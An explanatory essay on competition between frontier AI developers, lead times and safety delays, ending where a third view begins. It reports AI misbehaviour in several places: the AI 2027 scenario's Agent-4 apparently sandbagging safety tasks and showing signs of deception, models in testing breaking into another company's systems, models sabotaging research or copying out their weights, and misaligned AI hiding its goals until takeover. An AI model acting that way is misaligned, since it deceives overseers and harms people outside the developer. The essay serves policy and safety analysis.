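# Will a less careful rival deploy advanced AI first? Lead times and competition between AI developers

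## What the question asks

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and making such a system safe takes time. If the leading company waits to deploy a powerful system until it trusts the system, a less careful rival may deploy an equally powerful one first, and the leader's caution may then have achieved very little. Whether this would happen depends largely on how far behind the rival is and how long each company waits.

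*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes almost exactly this situation. By September 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain has not released Agent-4 to the public, but it runs 300,000 copies internally, mostly on research, and also lets the model handle its cybersecurity. Tests then show that Agent-4 does better at certain safety tasks when random noise disrupts it, almost as if it had been quietly sabotaging its work, and probes of its internal activity keep picking up signs of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back its predecessor, and use that to design a model people can understand, even if it is less capable. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese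 rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Parts of this now have real counterparts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models still in safety testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development in response. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) pairs his statement with a remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which is the same worry OpenBrain's managers have about DeepCent.

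The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed races between AI projects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a small mathematical model of teams that can trade safety for speed. Bostrom argued in a 2017 article on openness that freely sharing results brings competitors closer together, which leaves the leader less time for caution. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that article, among others, for the worry that developers "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's more hopeful 2024 argument that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

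### The terms

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. For a given level of capability, such as the ability to do most of an AI researcher's job, the leader is the developer that reaches it first, the runner-up is the one that would reach it next, and the lead is the number of months between the two dates. The lead depends on the capability chosen, so a company could be six months ahead at writing software and level with its rivals at biology.

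Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend and remain responsive to human oversight. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, without specifying whether the intentions that count are those of developers, users or society as a whole. The safety delay is the extra time a developer takes before deployment to make a system safe. Many writers call this delay the alignment tax when they measure it as a cost. Ordinary product work before a launch doesn't affect the comparison between companies if it takes all of them about equally long.

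Deployment means putting a model to real use, either publicly or internally. Public deployment makes the model available to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Agent-4 is an example of very large-scale internal deployment.

### Why internal use already matters

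An AI model may be able to do harm even if nobody outside the company can use it. Most other products do little harm before they are released, since the main danger is to the customer. A car that never leaves the factory, for example, doesn't crash into anyone on the road.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI breaks this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists three ways an unreleased model can hurt people outside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Employees can secretly misuse it. The model can also sabotage research or copy its own weights outside the company if it pursues goals nobody intended, possibly during training. Stopping internal use removes the dangers that come from that use, but METR points out that theft remains possible for as long as the weights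 exist and security is weak. The Hugging Face breach is a real example of harm before release, although it came from testing rather than everyday internal use.

Internal use also changes the race. A company's own researchers are among its scarcest and most expensive workers, and a model that can do their job helps build its successor. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that this would create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies are best placed to extend their lead. They also predicted that companies would release less to the public as internal uses became more valuable. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) described developers as relying increasingly on highly capable models for their own engineering and research, while policymakers and the public still had little visibility into this use. *Internal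 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies' internal choices determine what the public later gets, and that these choices escape the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix a released product.

So a leader that keeps a model from its customers for nine months, while thousands of copies work in its own data centres, has delayed only external deployment. The first developer to deploy a system internally may not be the first to deploy one externally. OpenBrain is already the first to use a system like Agent-4 internally, but DeepCent could still be the first to sell one.

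### The basic condition

Count the months from the day the leader reaches the capability in question. Call the lead L, the leader's safety delay s₁ and the runner-up's safety delay s₂. The leader deploys in month s₁. The runner-up reaches the capability in month L and deploys in month L + s₂. The runner-up is therefore first when L + s₂ is smaller than s₁, or, rearranged:

**s₁ − s₂ > L**

In words, the runner-up deploys first when the leader's safety delay minus the runner-up's exceeds the lead.

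If the leader reaches a capability 6 months before the runner-up but waits 9 months to deploy it, and the runner-up waits only 1 month, the runner-up deploys first. Counting from when the leader reaches the capability, the runner-up reaches it in month 6 and deploys in month 7, while the leader deploys in month 9. The runner-up is first by 2 months because the delays differ by 8 months, which is 2 more than the lead.

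Now suppose the runner-up spends 4 months on safety. It deploys in month 10, a month after the leader. If both spend 9 months, or both spend 3 years, the leader keeps its whole six-month advantage. The leader loses its place only if its safety delay is more than six months longer than the runner-up's.

The same sum, L + s₂, is how long the leader can wait without the runner-up deploying first, which is 7 months in the first example. People sometimes call this window the lead, but it includes the runner-up's own delay. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* is about a scenario of this kind from the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky. In it, an imaginary company called Magma has 6 months to 2 years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparably transformative system. Magma's actual lead could be much shorter than that if its rivals are careful too.

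With more than two developers, the condition has to hold against each rival. Say the runner-up is 6 months behind and as careful as the leader, while a third company is 8 months behind and doesn't wait. The third company deploys in month 8, a month before the leader and seven before the runner-up. Rendall and colleagues connect this kind of problem to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody.

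Deploying first also does not necessarily cause a disaster. The delays measure only the time spent on safety work, and nine months of it could fail where one month happened to be enough.

### Why the lead does not stay fixed

The arithmetic treats L as a constant, but in practice it changes, most obviously because of copying. A runner-up can use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It can also read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, or steal the weights. If copying cuts the six-month lead to three, the runner-up in the first example deploys in month 4 instead of month 7, five months before the leader. If it steals the finished model in month 2, it has the capability immediately and can deploy in month 3.

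Holding a model back makes it harder to distil, because distillation requires access to the model's outputs and a held-back model has no outside users. Thieves need only the weights, and a longer delay gives them more time to try. Theft also doesn't make the two companies permanently equal. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2, but still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

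Carelessness can also shorten the lead. Rendall and colleagues hold that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier from the start. If they are right, a careless runner-up would reach the capability sooner and also skip the wait at the end.

The outcome also depends on what the leader does while it waits. A company that delays one model but continues its research may stay ahead at the next level of capability, whereas a company with a six-month lead that stops all research for nine months will resume three months behind a rival that has kept up the same pace. OpenBrain's managers fear this second outcome, in which a pause in capabilities work gives China the lead. Losing the lead is worse than releasing one product second, and people arguing about "slowing down" often confuse the two.

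### The company lead and the national lead

People also shift between two meanings of "lead" when they discuss who is behind whom. The company lead is the gap between one American developer and the next, while the national lead is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. These gaps can be very different lengths.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the national lead at about seven months and attributes it to a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. The lead between companies looks much shorter. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes several American companies competing for first place at the start of 2026 and presents a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two domestic rivals only one month behind. The one-month gap is an assumption made for a story, but it can serve as an example.

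Suppose the leading American company waits 9 months before deploying its advanced AI and every other developer waits 1. If the company is one month ahead of its American rival, the rival deploys in month 2. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, the Chinese developer deploys in month 8. Both deploy before the leader, but the American rival does so six months before the Chinese developer, and it would still beat the leader if Chinese AI made no progress.

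The distinction matters because different kinds of restraint reduce different leads. Unilateral restraint, where one company slows down while its rivals remain free to continue, reduces the company lead. A common rule that binds every American developer roughly preserves their order and reduces the national lead instead. Bessent's objection is about the national lead. On these figures, a shared American delay of three or four months would shrink that lead without ending it, so the objection applies only to a longer delay. It has little bearing on whether one company can safely wait while its American rivals continue.

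As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete in the United States. The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and much of their influence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral, in Paris, is the main European developer.

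### How careless is careless?

People often describe the rival as one "without alignment concern", and some developers come close to that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI. Several were run by people who dismissed safety worries, though a project on that list may not be near the frontier. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described competitors who may not care about the risks and would see an Anthropic slowdown as good for their own chances and recruiting.

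The essay *Ten people on the inside* describes a more ordinary case. Its company pays occasional lip service to AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, least of all the possibility that a model is deliberately scheming against its developers. A handful of its staff do care. Such a company would probably do some safety work before deploying, but much less than those employees would like.

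In the basic condition, all of this depends only on the size of s₂. If the lead is 6 months and the leader waits 9, the runner-up deploys first only if s₂ is less than 3 months. A runner-up that spends ten weeks on safety therefore deploys first, even if it is sincere about the risks. A short delay doesn't prove indifference either, since a developer with better safety methods, or with methods the leader has published, could do the same work in less time.

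## First view: if the careful developer stops, a careless one takes its place

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case starkly. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people, will kill everyone. Most of the list is about why alignment is hard, but a few early points about competition explain why he thinks the leading developer can't simply decide not to build AGI.

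GPUs, the chips that train AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. As a result, developers with less and less computing power will be able to build AGI. Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so the leader has to solve alignment against a deadline. Elsewhere in the list, he gives a deadline of six months and names Facebook AI Research as the rival. He accused that laboratory's leaders of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety.

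Yudkowsky argues that if all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless progress in chips and software stopped completely worldwide. Building an AI too weak to do harm wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't stop another developer, such as Facebook, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first developer with AGI has to use it for a "pivotal act", something big enough to keep everyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he doesn't advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power required. He thinks an AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so its developer would have to get alignment right on the first try.

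The argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI above some level of capability would kill everyone, so nobody gets a second try.
2. Within months or a few years of the leader reaching that level, several other developers will reach it too.
3. At least one of them will build such a system without aligning it.
4. The leader can't stop them by holding back, or by building a weak and safe system.
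5. Aligning a system strong enough to stop them takes longer than the time available.

If the first four premises are true, a leader that stops alone only delays the disaster. The fifth means that a leader that continues will fail too. It is about the deadline and the lack of second chances. Yudkowsky thinks people could work out alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### The companies' version

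Anthropic uses a milder form of the argument to explain why it builds AI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives three reasons for doing safety research at the frontier rather than behind it. First, some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI models argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Third, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. The company acknowledges that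 this research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

OpenAI's chief scientist gives a similar account of his own company in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that OpenAI sought much more computing power than it had first planned because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defensive, because powerful, aligned AI is needed to secure critical computer systems before other people's AI agents break into them. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

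Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) applies the argument to pausing. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark say that slowing down to prepare for this would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. They write that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would put a different company in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. Anthropic gives the same reasoning in its revised scaling policy, which sets its rules for developing more capable models. Futurism quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the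 pace".

Anthropic therefore expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification matters because a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead, but it is the hard part because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Favaro and Clark mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, but they admit that arrangements like it took decades to build. Anthropic's conditions can't be met yet, since the means of checking don't exist.

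Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they would join a pause. Four days after Anthropic's essay, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

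Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic's call to slow down is genuine, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who is quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The article also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the call. But Giansiracusa accepts Anthropic's premise about rivals. He thinks a slowdown is impossible because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

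### The same premise, opposite advice

Yudkowsky and the companies agree that one developer would not prevent dangerous AI by stopping alone. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to stop everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, he assigned that job to an aligned AGI. By 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares were calling for collective action on an unprecedented scale, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. The companies conclude that they should stay ahead of their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026), but he still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

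Much of this disagreement is about the fifth premise. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that alignment will fail on the present course. Anthropic's 2023 statement treats the difficulty of alignment as unknown and describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic says that in that case nobody should build one, and its own job would be to warn others. So if Anthropic came to agree with Yudkowsky about alignment, its advice would be close to his.

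Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it deploys advanced AI first, and a careless one has a 60% chance. If the careful developer gives up first place to the careless one, the risk rises by 40 percentage points. Now suppose the careful developer gives up its place to campaign for stopping everyone. If success would remove the risk completely and failure would leave the careless developer first, the campaign would need a better than two-in-three chance of success to bring the risk below 20%.

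With numbers closer to Yudkowsky's view, staying in front reduces the risk only from 99% to 97%. The campaign is then worth it if it has a little over a 2% chance of working. So two people can agree about the rivals, and even about the odds of a global halt, but still give a careful company opposite advice.

A company may also learn too late which scenario it is in. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. A developer that plans to stay in the lead until the evidence turns bad is therefore relying on that evidence to appear while there is still time to act.

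### Which premises depend on the lead and the rival

The case against stopping for good doesn't depend on the second premise, that the lead is short. If the leader never builds the system, a runner-up will build it eventually, whether it is six months or ten years behind, so stopping alone only delays the disaster. The length of the lead does matter for the fifth premise, which compares the time available with the time alignment takes. It also matters for temporary pauses, because a leader that pauses for less than its lead is still in front when it resumes, provided that its rivals don't speed up. Favaro and Clark's claim that a lone pause would change who the front-runner is therefore holds only for pauses longer than the lead. For Anthropic that could be almost any pause. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects the company to end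 up with less than a month of usable lead.

The third premise introduces the careless rival. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that at least one of the developers that eventually reach the dangerous level is careless, which is a weaker assumption than the companies make. If five developers reach that level and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five are is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a two-in-three chance that at least one isn't. The companies' argument compares the leader with whichever developer would replace it. If Anthropic stopped and an equally careful company took its place, Anthropic would lose money and influence, but the world would be about as safe as before. The replacement might well be OpenAI, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. If OpenAI is the replacement, the case for Anthropic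 staying in front depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI, and comparing Anthropic with the most reckless developer imaginable would exaggerate the benefit.

The five developers are a problem for the companies too. A careful company that reaches advanced AI first hasn't stopped the fifth from following, so it has to use its lead to make a careless follower less likely or less harmful. CA23 concedes that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both would make a careless follower less likely, and Pachocki's defensive systems would limit the damage if one appeared anyway. Yudkowsky replies that any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop the followers, which leaves a pivotal act, meaning the use of a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.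 According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy does end in a gamble on such an act.

The argument also assumes that the rival's system would be about as dangerous as the leader's. *AGI Ruin* treats danger as a fixed threshold of capability, so an AI that can build molecular machines to kill everyone is deadly even if a better AI exists elsewhere. On that view, a six-month lead protects nobody by itself. Pachocki's argument about defence makes the danger partly relative, since an AI that breaks into computers is less of a threat once a better one has found the flaws and people have fixed them. To the extent that danger is relative, a leader that stops makes the follower's system more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, which is a reason to keep going. Which view is right probably depends on the harm. People can often patch software in days, but they can't protect a whole population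 from an engineered pathogen that quickly.

### An argument every competitor can use

Every competitor can make the companies' argument at the same time, and several have. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men co-founded OpenAI later that year. Musk worried as much about power as about carelessness. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he feared that Demis Hassabis, of Google's DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused developer. By July 2023 Musk had a new company, xAI, and Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that he and Altman were racing each other to build superintelligence because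 both thought AI could wipe out humanity.

They can't all be the most careful developer. And if each continues because the others will, the race they all describe as inevitable consists largely of their own decisions. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He said that people at the companies are frightened of what they are building and would like someone to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anyone can. He thinks they are wrong, because nobody could continue at anything like the present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Yudkowsky uses the spread of chips to argue that nobody can opt out, but Krueger is talking about the enormous concentrations of chips in data centres, which governments can find and control much more easily.

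Defenders can answer that an argument isn't wrong just because everybody can use it. One company may be more careful than the rest, and even CA23 says that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's. A company also can't end the race just by noticing that its rivals reason the same way. If each company prefers a joint stop to a race but would rather race than stop alone, both outcomes are stable, and moving from a race to a joint stop requires each company to be assured that the others will stop too. Anthropic's conditional offer makes sense in that situation, but it is much less useful if some company would most like to continue while the others stop, because that company has a reason to cheat.

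In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends roughly this position. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a careful company is morally obliged to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Alexander thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival and wants people to work for one, but he objects to careful companies giving up their lead with no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

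The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a lone pause can have conditions too. A company could stop its frontier training runs first, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. If it was six months ahead and tried this for two months, it would still be about four months ahead when it resumed. Irving also doubts that companies are good at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, and he sees this as a reason to question whether a conditional agreement is easier to get than a simple pause. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really followed. It would also need a long enough lead to wait for them to decide. A company three weeks ahead might well lose first place before they did.

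## Second view: the leader has time to spend on safety

The second view is that a lead gives the leader time to spend on making its systems safe, which is also the main idea in Irving's plan for a temporary lone pause. The leader can protect its lead from thieves and imitators and try to extend it. People who hold this view can agree that a careless rival would eventually build the same system, but they think the months before then are valuable and the leader should use them.

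A leader can spend its lead on safety without pausing its capability work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs a year of full-speed work to reach a dangerous level of capability, so the rival would get there in month 18. The leader could work at full speed for a year and then spend six months on safety alone. It could also work at two-thirds speed for all 18 months and put the other third of its effort into safety. Either way, it uses up its six-month lead and can't spend it again at the next level of capability.

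### Plans A to D

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk*, which sets out four plans, each for a different level of political will to reduce the risk. Nick Marsh describes the same plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. This scenario, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

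*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates for each plan by Eli Lifland, another co-author of the scenario. Lifland assumes that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The times run from when AI can do all of a company's programming to when AI is capable of taking over. The last column gives the chance that misaligned AI does take over.

| Plan | Political will | Time on the clock | Takeover risk |
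|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | About 6 years | 28% |
| B | The US government is committed but has no deal, and sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+ | The US government regulates its own companies, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| C | The leading company slows down by choice | About 1.1 years | 60% |
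| D | Companies race, with as little as 1% of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 75% |

Plan A adds about five years to Plan D's one year, B adds one to two years, C+ adds six months and C adds little more than a month. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Plan A is also one of the least likely. The five authors who gave odds put it at 3% to 15% and Plan D at 25% to 50%.

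Plan C lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, which seems like a lot for a delay of about five weeks. Some of that improvement probably comes from the company's attitude rather than the delay. Marsh describes the leader in Plan C as somewhat concerned about alignment, while in Plan D only a handful of its employees are. A concerned company would also spend more on safety during the months when it wasn't slowing down.

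Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree widely about what a short delay can achieve. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover in the Plan C story in *AI 2040* at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. For Plan D, Greenblatt's figure is 45% and Kokotajlo's is 90%. The two sets of estimates rest on somewhat different assumptions, but Greenblatt seems to think that Plan C more than halves the risk compared with Plan D, and Kokotajlo that it reduces the risk by less than a quarter.

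In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says the safety work will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough. He argues that a clever misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't just test, find the fault and fix it. He also expects them to have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence.

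Nate Soares doubts even Plan A. In a reaction quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He sees some value in trying, mainly because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. If Soares is right, the leader could spend years on safety without making AI much safer.

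### Why Plan C depends on the company's own lead

Under Plan C, no rule binds the leader's rivals, so the time available is the leader's own lead plus any delay the rivals choose. Marsh describes the leader gathering as much computing power as it can to pull ahead, then using the time gained to work on alignment. But a company that speeds up to build a lead also brings dangerous systems closer.

Hamamoto recounts how the plan goes in *AI 2040*. The leading American company reluctantly pauses when it is about to automate its research completely. Its competitors catch up, and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they could spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and AI systems go back to building their successors. *AI 2040* calls the plan "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". It says a few months is too short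 for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

A company might not have even those few months. *AI 2027* predicted gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies, but in February 2026 its authors found gaps closer to zero to two months. Lifland counts a slowdown as Plan C only if it lasts at least a month, which may be longer than the leader's whole lead.

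### A rule for every American company

The US government could instead slow every American developer equally and spend the longer lead over China.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes doing this in stages. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. One of two longer-lasting rules would follow:

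- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They have to publish the safety research. Regulators can't easily tell safety work from capabilities work, but a company gains little from capabilities work that it must share with its competitors.
- Companies may use AI in their AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor.

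The final stage would limit the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set the maximum allowed. The group thinks this is the best arrangement if a government runs it well, but also the easiest to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

The group puts America's raw lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms, so a halt would leave them with less to copy. If China is now six months behind and keeping pace, taking a year to catch up would mean progressing at half its current speed. Kokotajlo says that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. Much of the proposal depends on the one-year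 estimate. If Chinese developers could maintain their speed without new American models, the United States would have only 4 to 8 months before China caught up.

In an example from the AI Futures Project, going from fully automated programming to AI that beats top experts at almost every kind of thinking takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Spending time on safety cuts that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The 40% figure is lower than Lifland's 55% for Plan C+, which is a median over good and bad ways of carrying out the plan.

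For three frontier companies, the group converts its 40% total risk into an average risk limit of roughly 1% a month. If that limit applies to each company separately, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months. But a slowdown is supposed to make the process longer, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6%, so extra months help only if they make each month considerably safer.

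### What ordinary safety rules cost

Existing safety laws require much less than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

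Alexander starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of safety testing. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, which is 0.1% of the $25 billion he gives as the minimum cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real figure to about 1%, and he adds another 1% for likely future demands such as outside audits. If training costs 2% more, the advantage falls from tenfold to 9.8-fold.

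The first step looks too generous. If ten times the computing power were worth one to two years, Chinese models should be further behind than the 4 to 8 months that the AI Futures Project estimates. Alexander says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Correcting this hardly changes his answer, because a 2% cost uses up only three to six days of the lead on his conversion, and even fewer days if the lead is shorter. If he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten, the loss is still only one to two months.

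The second step works for testing and paperwork, but not for rules that make companies wait. A compulsory three-month wait takes three months off the lead even if it costs nothing. The pacing proposal would also take far more computing power away from research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies now use about half of their computing power for these. Cutting that to 5% would be a tenfold reduction, and if Chinese companies kept using half, the two countries would have about equal amounts for research. Alexander accepts that Chinese competition could one day be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially. His calculation is a good argument against the claim that SB 53 will lose the race, but not against the claim that a long pause would.

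He also compares safety rules with chip sales. According to figures he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, allowing exports of advanced chips could cut America's advantage over China in new computing power from 10–30 times to about two times.

### Enlarging the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for extending America's AI lead over China. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, blocking Chinese companies from using American chips abroad, and preventing them from distilling American models.

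The essay compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a long lead, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

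Several American companies share the frontier in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, so they would still need a common rule, like those in the pacing proposal, to turn the national lead into time for safety. The American lead is still growing in 2028 in that scenario, so the companies have evidently not used much of it to slow down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.

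Trying to enlarge a lead can also provoke the rival. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan B, cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war. Anthropic's measures are much milder, but Marsh argues that anything that improves America's position in a race gives China more reason to want a deal and the United States less. Which effect matters more depends on which country is resisting a deal. Kokotajlo tentatively guesses that it would be the United States, in which case a bigger lead would make a deal less likely. Anthropic instead expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead.

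Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably already made cooperation harder, partly because smuggling leaves chips in China that even the Chinese government can't locate. That means China couldn't prove it was keeping to an agreement. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

Even if a lead doesn't provoke rivals, it is useless if the leader never spends it. A month of delay is probably worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment research, so the leader has a good reason to save its lead. But the same reason applies again every month, so the leader could keep saving it. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to slow down once AI has automated programming might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. If a month of delay later is worth three times as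 much as a month now, saving it makes sense only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that someone will use it.

Some of the group's members think slowing down sharply now would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them want to start with a moderate version, such as requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research, so that the government has some practice before it needs to do more.

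## Third view: the leader is itself the danger, and the race is partly of its own making

Some critics reject the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that the leader is the careful developer and somebody else is the danger. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI, a leading developer. The critics point out that the leaders are building the most powerful systems, and that rivals are hurrying partly because the leaders are.

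### When stopping beats racing

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses simple games to show why it could be wrong to call the competition an arms race, as people often do.

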